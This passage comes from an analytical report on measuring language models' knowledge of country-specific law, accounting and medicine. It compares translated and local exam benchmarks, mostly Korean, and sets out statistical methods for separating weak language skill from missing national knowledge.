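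If the answer options hint at the right answer more often in MMLU's American questions than in the Korean ones, or less often, the gap between scores on the two tests partly reflects how well the examiners wrote the wrong options. The firm can check this by running both tests with only the answer options shown. It can then compare those scores or drop the questions that the model gets right from the options alone.

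These confounds don't justify reading a translated law score as evidence of Korean legal knowledge. Several of them could inflate the gap between translated and local scores, and only contamination of the Korean questions would clearly shrink it. Still, a large gap in law and a small one in medicine is what one would expect if the translated questions mostly test American law, and the audit of individual questions independently supports this explanation. The comparison can't reliably show how many points of the gap are due to jurisdiction.

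### Comparing questions within Korean exams

Comparing questions that all come from Korea also avoids these problems. Lee and colleagues gathered 3,466 exam questions with images and identified 300 that depend on Korean knowledge, such as statutes, official standards and administrative categories. These were concentrated in law and ethics and in business and public administration. Models scored up to 13.43% lower on the Korean-specific questions than on the others.

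Both groups of questions are in Korean and come from the same kinds of official exam, so translation can't account for the difference. The subjects differ, though, and the drop applies to unusually hard questions, because Lee and colleagues started with about 68,000 and removed every one that any of four models answered correctly. The firm could make the same comparison on an ordinary bar exam by labelling each question according to whether its answer depends on a Korean rule.

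### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2025

Hong and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and newer models have since overtaken them. The best open model in their study, DeepSeek R1, averaged 71.3% on KMMLU-Pro. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, reports a score of 78.4% for the company's open model, slightly above the best commercial model of early 2025. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that another Korean model led a group of recent open models on the same benchmark.

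Those averages don't show how well the models know Korean law, because law makes up only 696 of the 2,822 questions, or about a quarter. A model could reach 78.4% overall by scoring 78.4% in every subject, or by scoring 43% in law and 90% on everything else.

Upstage also reports 75.5% on KBL, a Korean legal benchmark, the best result of the six models it compared. Hong and colleagues took their bar questions from KBL, which also includes other legal tasks, so the 75.5% isn't directly comparable with Claude's 56.0% on the bar exam. The higher score does suggest that current models know more Korean law than those of early 2025.

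The bar exam itself has the longest record, but its questions change every year, and Law&Company ran all the tests, including those of its own products.

| Bar exam | General models | Law&Company's product |
|---|---|---|
| 12th (2023) | GPT-3.5: 28.7%; GPT-4: 34% | BigCaseGPT: 53.3% |
| 14th (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 45.3%; GPT-4.5: 49.3% | SuperLawyer: 74% |

The general models improved by about 15 points in two years. The product built for Korean law outscored them by 19 points in 2023 and 25 in 2025. Every system taking a given exam got the same questions, in the same language and with the same number of options, so none of these can explain the gap. The most likely explanation is the access to Korean legal material that such a product adds.

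The gap between translated and local law scores has probably narrowed since then, partly because translated scores had less room to rise. Leading models already score around 90% on MMLU as a whole, while scores on Korean law had much further to go. Confirming this would require published law scores for a current model on both tests, separate from other subjects. Until a developer publishes them, the firm should ask for results by licence or run its own test of the model on the latest bar exam.

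### Other countries

Researchers outside Korea have mostly measured only local scores. Their results show that a model weak in Korean law is not necessarily weak in the law of other countries.

India is the clearest contrast. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the best human candidates on four Indian multiple-choice law exams, including the entrance test for postgraduate law courses and two recruitment exams for judges in Delhi. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top candidates on all four. Averaged over several years, its lead was 14.3 marks on the postgraduate test and 19.8 and 25.3 on the two judicial exams. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.1 to 12 marks below the top candidates on all four, and GPT-3.5 scored 25 to 77 marks below them.

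Comparing models with human candidates also partly controls for exam difficulty, since a hard exam lowers everyone's marks. The models may still have seen the questions in training, because past papers for popular exams circulate widely online.

India's results are plausible because India is a common-law country whose higher courts write their judgments in English, so training data that is mainly English will include a great deal of Indian law. These reasons don't apply to Korea, where statutes and judgments are mostly in Korean. An evaluator in a third country therefore can't assume the gap there will match India's or Korea's, and has to run the local exam.

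## Finding the country-specific parts of accounting and medicine

The comparison of Korean scores used medicine as a control for law, but only some medical knowledge, such as anatomy, is the same everywhere. Drug approvals and health law differ between countries. Accounting lies between medicine and law because it combines universal arithmetic with national tax and company rules.

In Singh and colleagues' annotations of MMLU, reviewers marked 68% of the humanities questions, a group that includes law, as culturally sensitive. They marked 18% in four business subjects (36 of 200 questions) and 5% in seven medical subjects (19 of 350). The medical figure is probably too low, because the reviewers marked none of the 50 clinical knowledge questions, although the right treatment can depend on national guidelines.

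### Arithmetic, reporting standards and tax

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in two accounts. A shop that pays $2,400 for goods adds that amount to its inventory and subtracts it from its cash, whether it is in Seoul or New York. Cost calculations are also the same across countries. A factory with fixed costs of $50,000 that earns $10 on each unit breaks even at 5,000 units.

Reporting standards, the rules for the accounts that companies publish, differ between countries. American companies follow US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles). More than 140 countries and territories require most listed companies to use IFRS (International Financial Reporting Standards). Korea has required its own version, K-IFRS, for listed companies since 2011.

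The same goods can have different values under the two sets of standards. Suppose a shop buys 100 identical heaters at $10 each, later buys 100 more at $14 each, and then sells 150. The value of the remaining 50 depends on which heaters the accountant assumes were sold.

| Method | Cost of heaters sold | Value of the 50 left | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out (FIFO) | $1,700 | $700 | $1,300 |
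| Weighted average | $1,800 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Last in, first out (LIFO) | $1,900 | $500 | $1,100 |

US GAAP allows all three methods, but the IFRS standard on inventories, IAS 2, bars LIFO. The answer to an exam question about the lowest value the shop may report for the remaining heaters is therefore $500 under US GAAP and $600 under IFRS. The answer to a question about their value "under LIFO" is $500 everywhere, even though a listed Korean company could not use that figure in its accounts.

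Naming the country doesn't always determine the answer. An unlisted Korean company that follows the country's separate domestic standard may still choose LIFO, so a well-written question names the standard as well.

Tax rates and rules are specific to each country. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, using LIFO instead of FIFO lowers the shop's tax for the year by $42. US tax law allows the shop to use LIFO only if it also uses LIFO in its reports to shareholders.

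Many countries use IFRS, so an accounting question written in Australia would usually transfer to Korea better than an American one. The auditor still has to check the national version, since countries can adopt a new standard at different times or change parts of it. India's version, for example, differs from IFRS on some points.

### Company law in an accountancy exam

The first round of Korea's accountancy exam has 210 questions, 80 of them on company law and tax law. The stock-split question that Hong and colleagues print is from the company law part.

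A model can still rule out some of the five options without knowing Korean law. In two of them, a split leaves the number of shares and their face value unchanged, which contradicts the definition of a split. In another, the company's capital increases, which a split doesn't cause, although the printed option refers to issuing shares instead of splitting them, apparently by mistake.

That leaves two options that depend on Korean rules. The first, that the split takes effect for a shareholder who hands in share certificates during the notice period, is wrong because the split takes effect when the period ends. The second, that a split needs a special resolution of the shareholders, is correct. A model not trained on the Commercial Act could narrow the choice to these two and guess, with a 50% chance of being right.

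The answer key would be wrong in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Since 2023, a Delaware company with a single class of shares has generally been able to split them without a shareholder vote.

Country-specific subjects may also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this exam despite answering 78.8% of the questions correctly with reasoning on. Passing required an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject, and no model that Hong and colleagues tested met both criteria, so Claude must have scored below 40% in at least one subject. It made 44 errors in 208 questions. If the failed subject had 40 questions, at least 25 of the errors were there, and Claude answered more than 88% of the other questions correctly. Hong and colleagues don't name the subject, but company law and tax law are the most likely candidates.

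### Where medicine depends on the country

*PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,785 questions from 14 years of Iran's national residency and pre-residency exams and tested 41 models on 5,236 of them, in Persian and in a machine translation into English. The answer to one question depends on Iran's treatment guidelines. A 13-year-old has a dog bite and needs protection against tetanus, and the answer key gives a vaccine plus ready-made antibodies. Iranian children usually get their last routine dose at about six, and the Iranian protocol adds antibodies for such wounds when more than five years have passed. Western guidelines often recommend the vaccine alone if the last dose was within ten years.

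A model chose the vaccine alone when given the English version, but chose the Iranian answer when given the Persian original. The English text doesn't mention Iran, so the language was the only clue to which country's protocol applied. Adding "in Iran" to the translation would supply that information.

Each model answered between 3% and 10% of the questions correctly only in Persian. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues checked such cases by hand and found that local context often explained them, but some came from medical terms whose meaning had shifted in translation. A model that is unsure between two options will also sometimes get a question right in only one language by luck. But the count misses every local question that a model got wrong in both languages. The range therefore shows that local content matters, but it doesn't measure how much of the exam is specific to Iran.

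Medicines differ between countries in approval, dose and ingredients. For a patient who has to pause the blood thinner warfarin, a Japanese adaptation of an American test replaced one form of heparin (enoxaparin) with another (unfractionated heparin). Sometimes the scoring rule has to change along with the drug name. In the same project, putting a Japanese cough syrup into a foreign question without rewriting the scoring rule would have penalised a correct statement about the syrup's ingredients.

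The most likely diagnosis depends partly on how common a disease is in a country, which no authority decides. Suppose a test detects 90% of infected people and gives a false positive in 5% of the others. Where 10% of patients have the disease, a positive result means a 67% chance of infection. Where 0.5% have it, the chance is only 8%. An exam question that asks whether a patient with a positive result is probably infected has opposite answers in the two places, unless the question states the prevalence.

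**Medical traditions.** *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reviews research arguing that the correct answer can differ between settings. The paper introducing CMB, a Chinese benchmark, for instance, objects that a single medical standard overlooks traditional Chinese medicine. Korea licenses doctors and pharmacists of traditional medicine separately, and their two exams supply 532 of the 1,205 medical questions in KMMLU-Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.4% on the exam for doctors of Korean medicine, against 92.7% on the physician exam. The Seoul firm would get a cleaner control for law by leaving out the traditional-medicine exams.

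### Health law and forbidden answers

Unlike most benchmarks, Japan's medical licensing exam includes "prohibited choices", wrong options that represent decisions a doctor in Japan must never make. A candidate who picks four or more fails regardless of the total score. Kasai, Kasai and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations*, tested OpenAI's models on the exams from 2018 to 2023. Each exam had about 400 questions, and the 2018 to 2022 exams each had between 26 and 40 prohibited options.

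GPT-4 reached the pass marks in all six years, though in 2023 it cleared the general section by one point. In the five years for which a list of prohibited options was available, it never picked more than one a year. ChatGPT picked five in 2019, and the older GPT-3 picked six in 2022.

In one question, a man dying of cancer at home begs his doctor to let him die that day. ChatGPT chose the option to help him die immediately and wrongly added that Japanese medical law recognises euthanasia. The correct option, asking him why he feels that way, would also be a sensible first response in the Netherlands, where euthanasia is legal under strict conditions. The answer key therefore still works there, but the legal reason for prohibiting the other option differs. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show how serious the mistake is, because it counts an illegal act the same as a harmless error.

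Another option prohibited in the Japanese exam may be good practice elsewhere. In one question, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has raised blood sugar, and ChatGPT chose to prescribe oral drugs to lower it if a change of diet didn't work. Japanese examiners prohibit this because it could harm the baby. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends metformin, an oral drug, when diet and exercise fail.

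Kasai and colleagues also found that ChatGPT, when asked about the duties of Japan's public health centres, picked a task that belongs to quarantine stations. Medical training material from another country wouldn't teach a model the difference.

A few law questions can decide whether a candidate passes the Korean pharmacist exam. Hong and colleagues report that o3-mini, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama-4-Maverick scored 88.9%, 86.7% and 89.7% overall but failed because they scored below the 40% minimum in law. The full exam has 350 questions, 20 of them on health and pharmacy law, and KMMLU-Pro contains 271 of the 350. If those 271 include all 20 law questions, Llama-4-Maverick got at most 7 of the law questions right (35%) and at least 94% of the rest, and a model that missed every law question could still score 92.6% overall.

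Mistral Small 3.1, a smaller open model, passed the pharmacist exam with an overall score of only 79.3%. Hong and colleagues credit it with three licences, and it reached the required average of 60% on only three exams, including this one. With so few law questions, luck may have helped it over the threshold, but the other three models failed despite higher overall scores.

### How much localisation changes a medical score

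*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Japanese study, measured the effect of country-specific content in advice to patients, where it is probably larger than in exams. The study adapted 79 consultations from HealthBench, a test in which a grader checks a model's written advice against physicians' criteria. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, and Japanese physicians revised and reviewed them. Of the 1,022 criteria in the adapted set, 335 (33%) had changed to fit Japan's health system. That share doesn't carry over to medical exams, because the sample contains only patient consultations and was balanced by how much adaptation each case seemed to need.

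Hisada and colleagues then graded the same answers from 18 models against both the translated criteria and the adapted ones. In the 44 cases where the patient's conversation stayed the same, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria with altered wording, and on 25.5% of those rewritten for Japan. Grading unchanged criteria a second time changed 7.3% of the verdicts, so most of the difference comes from the edits to the criteria.

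One case, about chest pain, came from a Brazilian conversation. The translated criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers met that requirement. The Japanese version requires 119 instead, and 48 answers met it. But across the whole test, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of the models changed little. Corrections in individual cases partly cancelled each other out, which is a reason to look at country-specific questions separately even when the total seems stable.

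Some local benchmarks don't separate country-specific questions from the rest. *VM14K* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a Vietnamese medical test of 14,000 questions in 34 specialties, including public health and traditional medicine. On a single attempt, DeepSeek R1 scored 78.2% and GPT-4o 72.7%. The paper reports results by difficulty and specialty but not by whether the answer is specific to Vietnam. Most of the models struggled with paediatrics, which includes vaccination schedules, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether local rules were the reason. Similarly, the Swedish questions in *Gold vs. Translation* combine a university entrance exam with licensing exams for four health professions.

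Language models also helped check the Vietnamese test's answer keys. Easy questions on which a model disagreed with the original source went to human experts first. This catches many errors, but it would miss a key that is out of date in the same way as the model's knowledge.

### Splitting a test before reading its score

A question belongs to the national part if a legislature, regulator, standard-setter or professional body could change its correct answer, or if the answer would differ for the same patient living elsewhere. Everything else is shared. The following procedure applies the rule to any professional exam:

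1. Have two people qualified in the country label each question before they see any model's answers. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call a question local because models got it wrong.
2. Label a question as national if any step needed to reach the answer depends on a national rule. The dog-bite question is national, even though the biology of tetanus is the same everywhere.
3. Give questions on international standards their own label, such as "IFRS", and count them as shared only among countries that apply the same version.
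4. Report the score and the number of questions for each part.

The overall score is *wN* + (1 − *w*)*S*, where *w* is the share of national questions, *N* is the accuracy on them and *S* is the accuracy on the rest. With the pharmacist figures above, *w* is 20/271, or 7.4%, so raising *N* from 35% to 100% would add less than 5 percentage points to the total.

For help with drug interactions, a pharmacy can rely mainly on *S*, which a well-translated test can help estimate. For advice on dispensing rules, it needs *N*, which only local questions can supply. A score of 40% on 20 questions has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Combining the law sections of five years' exams would reduce that to about 10, provided someone first checks the older answers against current law.

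## Telling weak language apart from missing legal knowledge

Suppose the Seoul firm splits a Korean exam into shared and national questions, and its candidate model gets only 40% of the national ones right. The model may not know the Korean rules, or it may know them but misread the questions. A model that lacks the rules needs the text of the statutes, but one that reads Korean badly will misread the statutes too, so the firm should choose a different model.

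Two controls help to separate weak Korean from missing knowledge of national law. The first compares the model's scores on shared and national questions, all in Korean. Poor Korean lowers both scores, while missing legal knowledge lowers only the national score. In the second, the firm translates the national questions into English and gives the model both versions. The English score should be higher if poor Korean was the problem, but the model should fail in both languages if it never learned the rules.

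| Shared questions in Korean | National questions in Korean | National questions in English | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Missing Korean law |
| Low | Low | High | Weak Korean |
| Low | Low | Low | A weak model, or both problems |
| High | High | Low | Something went missing in the English version |

### Shared and national questions in Korean

KMMMU, the benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, allows the comparison within one language. Lee and colleagues break down the results of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, by field. All questions were in Korean and had the same instructions.

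| Field | Korea-specific questions | Accuracy | Other questions | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and ethics | 82 | 27.6% | 22 | 65.2% | −37.5 |
| Business and public administration | 76 | 23.2% | 227 | 69.5% | −46.2 |
| Natural sciences | 31 | 17.2% | 792 | 42.4% | −25.1 |
| Engineering | 44 | 31.1% | 1,185 | 31.4% | −0.3 |
| Social sciences | 16 | 66.7% | 238 | 52.9% | +13.7 |

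The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores. In law and ethics, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 28 to 47 points, so the gap is large even allowing for the small number of questions. A model that correctly answers 65% of the other law and ethics questions in Korean evidently reads Korean well enough for this kind of exam, so weak Korean is a poor explanation for its 28% on the rest.

The engineering result is harder to interpret. The model got under a third of either kind of question right, not far above guessing, so there was little room for a gap to appear. The 0.3-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the model knows Korean technical standards as well as it knows general engineering.

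The law comparison has weaknesses too. The 22 other questions probably include some on ethics, which may be easier than any legal question. Lee and colleagues' filter for unusually hard questions may also widen the gap. A question about an obscure Korean rule passes the filter because no model has learned the rule. A shared question may pass only because smaller models misread the image, and a larger model can still answer it correctly.

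Lee and colleagues compare 11 open models, whose accuracy ranged from 22% to 30% on the Korea-specific questions and from 18% to 43% on the others. Larger models were better at general material but hardly better at Korean rules. Some of the smallest gaps came from models that did poorly on both kinds of question. HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Vision-3B, a small model from the Korean company Naver, did better on the Korea-specific questions than on the others, but it got only 24% of the Korea-specific ones right.

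### The same question in Korean and English

Lee and colleagues also translated the text of 200 Korea-specific questions into English, leaving the images in Korean. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.0%, and Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.0% to 40.0%. Each model answered every question in both versions, so each question has four possible outcomes: right in both, right only in Korean, right only in English, or wrong in both.

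| Outcome | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 52 | 78 |
| Right only in Korean | 33 | 38 |
| Right only in English | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong in both languages | 109 | 82 |

GPT-5 answered 85 of the 200 questions correctly in Korean and 58 in English. It got 52 right in both languages, 33 only in Korean and 6 only in English, so the difference between its scores comes entirely from the 39 questions it got right in one language only.

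The McNemar test uses just those 39. If the language made no difference, each would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 33 to 6, in either direction, is

2 × [C(39,0) + C(39,1) + … + C(39,6)] / 2³⁹ ≈ 0.000014,

where C(39,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 39. For Gemini's split of 38 to 2, the chance is about 0.0000000015. Luck doesn't explain either result.

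Weak Korean would have produced the opposite pattern, with more questions answered correctly only in English than only in Korean. Lee and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from local knowledge, not from processing Korean. The questions that a model missed in both languages fit that conclusion best, and they made up 55% of the total for GPT-5 and 41% for Gemini. Some of them may be hard for other reasons, though, such as a complicated diagram.

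Missing knowledge doesn't explain the 33 questions that GPT-5 got right only in Korean, since the model could answer them in that language. Putting a translated question beside a Korean image is also unusual and may have made some questions harder, as 69% of KMMMU's questions have text in the image. Lee and colleagues translated only Korea-specific questions, so we can't tell how much translation would have lowered the score on questions that aren't specific to Korea.

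### Ninety-one languages with English versions

INCLUDE-2.0, the local benchmark by Romanou and colleagues, provides that baseline. It has over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, and GPT-5.5 translated all of them into English, including the region-agnostic ones. The table gives average accuracy across all languages on the original questions and their English translations.

| Model | Region-agnostic, original | Region-agnostic, English | Region-conditional, original | Region-conditional, English |
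|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 75.9% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9% | 72.1% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 64.0% | 68.8% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.7% | 66.8% | 55.1% | 58.8% |

In the original languages, the three strongest commercial models score 1 to 3 points lower on region-conditional questions than on region-agnostic ones. Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, scores 9.7 points lower, and several other open models score at least 8 points lower.

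Llama 3.1-70B's gap between region-agnostic and national questions is unusually small in the original languages, at 1.6 points, but it is 8 points in English. The model scores 10 points lower on region-agnostic questions in the original languages than in English, so its weak command of those languages lowers the baseline. A small gap is reassuring only if the region-agnostic score is high.

The region-conditional category includes school grading systems, prescription policies and disputed historical interpretations as well as legal rules. INCLUDE-2.0 has 15,027 law questions, about 7% of the total, but Romanou and colleagues don't report accuracy on them separately. The region-agnostic questions also come from other subjects, such as mathematics and physics, and may be easier or harder than the regional ones for reasons unrelated to place. The Seoul firm can't get a law score from this table,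 and it is unknown how many of the 1,607 Korean-language questions in INCLUDE-2.0 are about law.

Romanou and colleagues sort every answer into the same four outcomes as in the Korean test and use the "wrong in both" group to look for facts that models lack. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models together do no better than guessing in either language. Among questions about fixed regional facts, 13.6% are knowledge-dark, compared with 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. The researchers exclude region-conditional questions from this figure because a model that fails one may know the right rule but apply another country's.

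### Subtracting the effect of language

Romanou and colleagues use the region-agnostic questions to estimate how much of a model's failure comes from language alone. Their measure starts with the questions that a model gets right in English and takes the share that it gets wrong in the original language. They calculate this share for region-specific questions (*D*spec), which include the region-conditional ones, and for region-agnostic questions (*D*agn), and subtract:

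Δ = *D*spec − *D*agn.

This is a difference-in-differences calculation, which compares how much two groups change. Suppose the firm gives a model 100 shared and 100 national questions in Korean and English, with these hypothetical results:

| Outcome | Shared | National |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 60 | 38 |
| Right only in English | 15 | 12 |
| Right only in Korean | 5 | 11 |
| Wrong in both | 20 | 39 |

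The model gets 75 shared questions right in English and loses 15 of them in Korean, so *D*agn is 20%. It gets 50 national questions right in English and loses 12 of them in Korean, so *D*spec is 24%. Δ is therefore 4 points. Because the model also loses 20% of the shared questions, most of its loss on national questions seems to come from weak Korean. Only the extra 4 points suggest that it has more trouble recalling Korean law in Korean than in English.

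The published results look much like this for many open models. Llama 3.1-8B loses 57.5% of the region-specific questions that it can answer in English, but it also loses 54.2% of the region-agnostic ones, so its main problem is language. Δ is 3.9 points for Qwen 3.5-27B and −1.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and no model has a Δ above 5.8.

Even the small positive values may not reflect a real difficulty with regional knowledge, because lucky guesses push Δ up. A model with equal command of both languages might know 70% of the shared answers and 50% of the national ones, and guess separately in each language when it doesn't know. Some of its correct English answers would then be lucky guesses that it gets wrong in Korean. On average, it would lose 7% of its correct English answers on shared questions and 15% on national ones, so Δ would be almost 8 points with no language effect. In practice, guesses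 in the two languages are probably not independent, which makes the bias smaller, but a positive Δ of 4 or 5 points is still weak evidence of difficulty with regional knowledge.

Δ also leaves out the questions that a model gets right only in the original language. The firm's example has 11 such national questions and 5 such shared ones. Plain accuracy includes them. The Korean score is 10 points below the English score on shared questions (65 against 75) but only 1 point below on national questions (49 against 50). After subtracting the 10-point general weakness in Korean, the model does 9 points better in Korean than in English on national questions, even though Δ is positive. The firm should therefore report all four outcomes, not only Δ.

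*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison that counts both directions. It tested roughly 80 models in 13 languages, including Korean, on culture-specific and culture-agnostic questions. Because accuracy is hard to compare when one set of questions is harder, it used the Rasch model from educational testing. This gives each question a difficulty *b* and each model an ability *θ*, and sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *θ*)). Each model gets a separate ability for each question type and language.

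On culture-agnostic questions, ability was 0.79 lower on average in the local language than in English. A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time in English would therefore do so about 51% of the time in the local language. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted this general disadvantage, ability on culture-specific questions was higher in the local language than in English in 98% of model-language combinations. Models seem to recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, but their weaker command of that language often hides the advantage.

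Translation may inflate that result. The culture-agnostic questions come from Global-MMLU and were translated into the local languages, while the culture-specific questions come from local sources and were translated into English. If translation damages a question, it lowers the local-language score in the first set and the English score in the second, and both errors favour the local language in the final subtraction. Zhang and colleagues kept only the English translations that native speakers rated highly, which reduces the problem for the culture-specific set.

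### Why English versions score lower

On region-specific questions, all four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested did better in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. McNemar tests for each combination of model and language found a significant difference in 210 of 355 cases, 208 of them in favour of the original. But 18 of 20 open models did better in English. For the strongest models, weak language skill is therefore no longer the obvious explanation for errors, and the open question is why they score lower in English.

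The language of a question may affect which country's rule a model applies, as seems to have happened with the Iranian dog-bite question. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts on topics such as unemployment insurance without naming a country. When the instructions required a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. A model could similarly lose marks on a Korean law question asked in English by applying American law.

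The language of a question is an unreliable signal of which country it is about, though. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, in 12 languages, questions whose answers vary by country, such as the legal drinking age. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer would be right by coincidence for 26% of the questions, but it appeared in 50% of the replies. Usually the model gave it alongside the local answer, but in 6.5% of replies the model gave it instead of the local one. So a question in Korean that names no country can also draw an American answer.

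The instructions in INCLUDE-2.0 already tell the model which country a question is from, which supplies much of the missing information. The strongest models still scored lower on region-conditional questions in English, by 4.6 points for GPT-5.5 and about 8 for Claude and Gemini, so a missing country can't be the whole explanation.

Translation can also remove distinctions that the answer depends on. Korean regulations have separate terms for a "small vehicle", defined by engine size, and a "passenger vehicle", defined by the number of seats. In a KMMMU question about these categories, Qwen3-VL-235B merged the two terms into one English expression while reasoning and applied the wrong standard. The question was in Korean, so a model can lose a legal term even when the question hasn't been translated. According to *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), translation errors of this kind account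 for a substantial part of models' wrong answers when they reason in English.

Terminology doesn't explain all the losses either. Some of GPT-4o's losses on the Taiwanese questions that Chen and colleagues translated into English involved local numerical thresholds, which translation doesn't change. The model may have applied another country's threshold, or the Taiwanese figure may have been harder to recall in English.

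The region-agnostic questions in INCLUDE-2.0, whose answers are the same in every country, help to estimate how much of the loss in English has to do with place. Gemini 3.5 Flash loses 5.6 points on them in English. General translation damage could cause that loss. So could contamination, if the original exam papers were in the model's training data, because the English versions are new. Gemini loses 8.0 points on region-conditional questions, so subtracting the 5.6 leaves only 2.4 points that have to do with place. Claude Opus 4.7 loses 1.0 point on region-agnostic questions and 8.2 on region-conditional ones, which leaves 7.2. Both models were given the same translations, so faulty translation alone can't account for the difference between them.

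### An experiment to separate the two explanations

The firm could vary the country label and the quality of the translation independently. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that naming the culture in an English question usually beats asking in the local language with no context, often by more than 10 points, so the label alone can matter a great deal. For 200 questions on Korean law, the results might look like this (the scores are invented):

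| Version of the questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Korean original, "under Korean law" added | 60% |
| Ordinary English translation, no country named | 44% |
| Ordinary English translation, "under Korean law" added | 52% |
| Korean lawyer's English translation, "under Korean law" added | 57% |

Here, naming the country recovers 8 of the 16 points lost in English, and better legal wording recovers another 5. The remaining 3 could be due to easier recall in Korean, memory of published exam papers, or chance.

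A lawyer's translation would often keep the Korean term in brackets after the English one. This reveals the country, so the comparison between the two translations is fair only when both name Korea. The firm should also put the shared questions, which have nothing to do with Korean law, through ordinary and expert translation to see how much each lowers scores.

A sample of 200 questions is barely enough to detect a gain of 5 points. That gain means the better translation gets 10 more questions right, perhaps by gaining 16 and losing 6. The McNemar test gives that split a p-value of about 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. One year's Korean bar exam has fewer than 200 questions, so the firm would need several years' papers.

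The audit of answer keys makes an easier check possible. For questions where Korean and American law lead to different options, the auditor already knows which option is right under American law. If the model picks that option more often in English than in Korean, it is mixing up jurisdictions. If its wrong answers spread evenly over the other options, lost terms or missing legal knowledge are more likely causes.

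### Putting the law in the prompt

Translating a question can't show whether a model that fails in both languages would succeed if given the rule. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 new questions on Bangladeshi law, half in Bangla and half in English. Each question came with five sections of the relevant act, one of which contained the answer. A model was marked correct only if it chose the right option in all four orders of the options, which guessing would achieve 0.4% of the time.

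Five of the six small models gained between 14.7 and 19.3 points from the supplied sections. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 76.7% to 94.0%. When Mahadi and colleagues replaced the section containing the answer with another from the same act, the model's score fell to 79.3%. The gain therefore came from the rule itself, not from having legal text in the prompt. These models understood the language well enough to use the rule but lacked knowledge of it.

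The sixth model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 28.7% without the law and 27.3% with it, so supplying the law didn't help. The model may read or reason too poorly to use a statute. Mahadi and colleagues pool the two languages in these results, so their figures don't show whether Bangla was the obstacle. The Seoul firm could check for a language problem by running the supplied-law test separately in Korean and English.

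The scoring program can also cause a low score, as probably happened to the Llama-4 models on the Korean licensing exams. Mahadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B further on Bangladeshi law and tested it on real bar questions. It gained 50 points over the original model when the scoring program accepted only one exact answer format, but 3 points when they took the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability. The extra training had mostly taught the model to write its answer in the expected form.

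## Testing whether a translated score can stand in for a local one

Finding out whether a model's Korean is weak or it doesn't know Korean law takes Korean law questions, which someone has to collect and check. A firm that only wants to choose a model might be able to skip that work. Its candidates' translated law scores are probably all too high, but if they are too high by about the same amount, the model that does best on the translated test is also the best at Korean law. The translated test can therefore be a good enough proxy for ranking models even when its scores are too high.

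### The best case for translated tests

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, had native speakers write 500 questions in each of 31 languages about locally relevant topics from Wikipedia. They also had human translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages. Eleven models ranked in the same order by average score on the local questions and on the translated ones. Using machine translation instead barely changed the order, although it lowered every model's average.

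The scores for single languages were much less stable. GPT-4o's local and translated scores differed by 22 points in one language, and by 14 points in the opposite direction in another. These differences largely cancel out over 30 languages, which helps to explain why the ranking held up. The models' average local scores also ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. The Seoul firm needs to know how the models rank in one language, and it can't learn that from an average.

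Image recognition has a longer record of the same pattern. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) review the evidence on ImageNet, a test in which models name the object in a photograph. When other researchers rebuilt the test set with new photographs, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking held. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about absolute error rates. The parallel with law is loose, though, because an object has the same correct label in both sets of photographs. The rebuilt ImageNet is more like a second American bar exam than a Korean one.

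### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how far two tests agree on the order of models. Take five invented models:

| Model | Translated law test | Korean law exam |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 58% |
| B | 86% | 61% |
| C | 80% | 50% |
| D | 71% | 41% |
| E | 60% | 33% |

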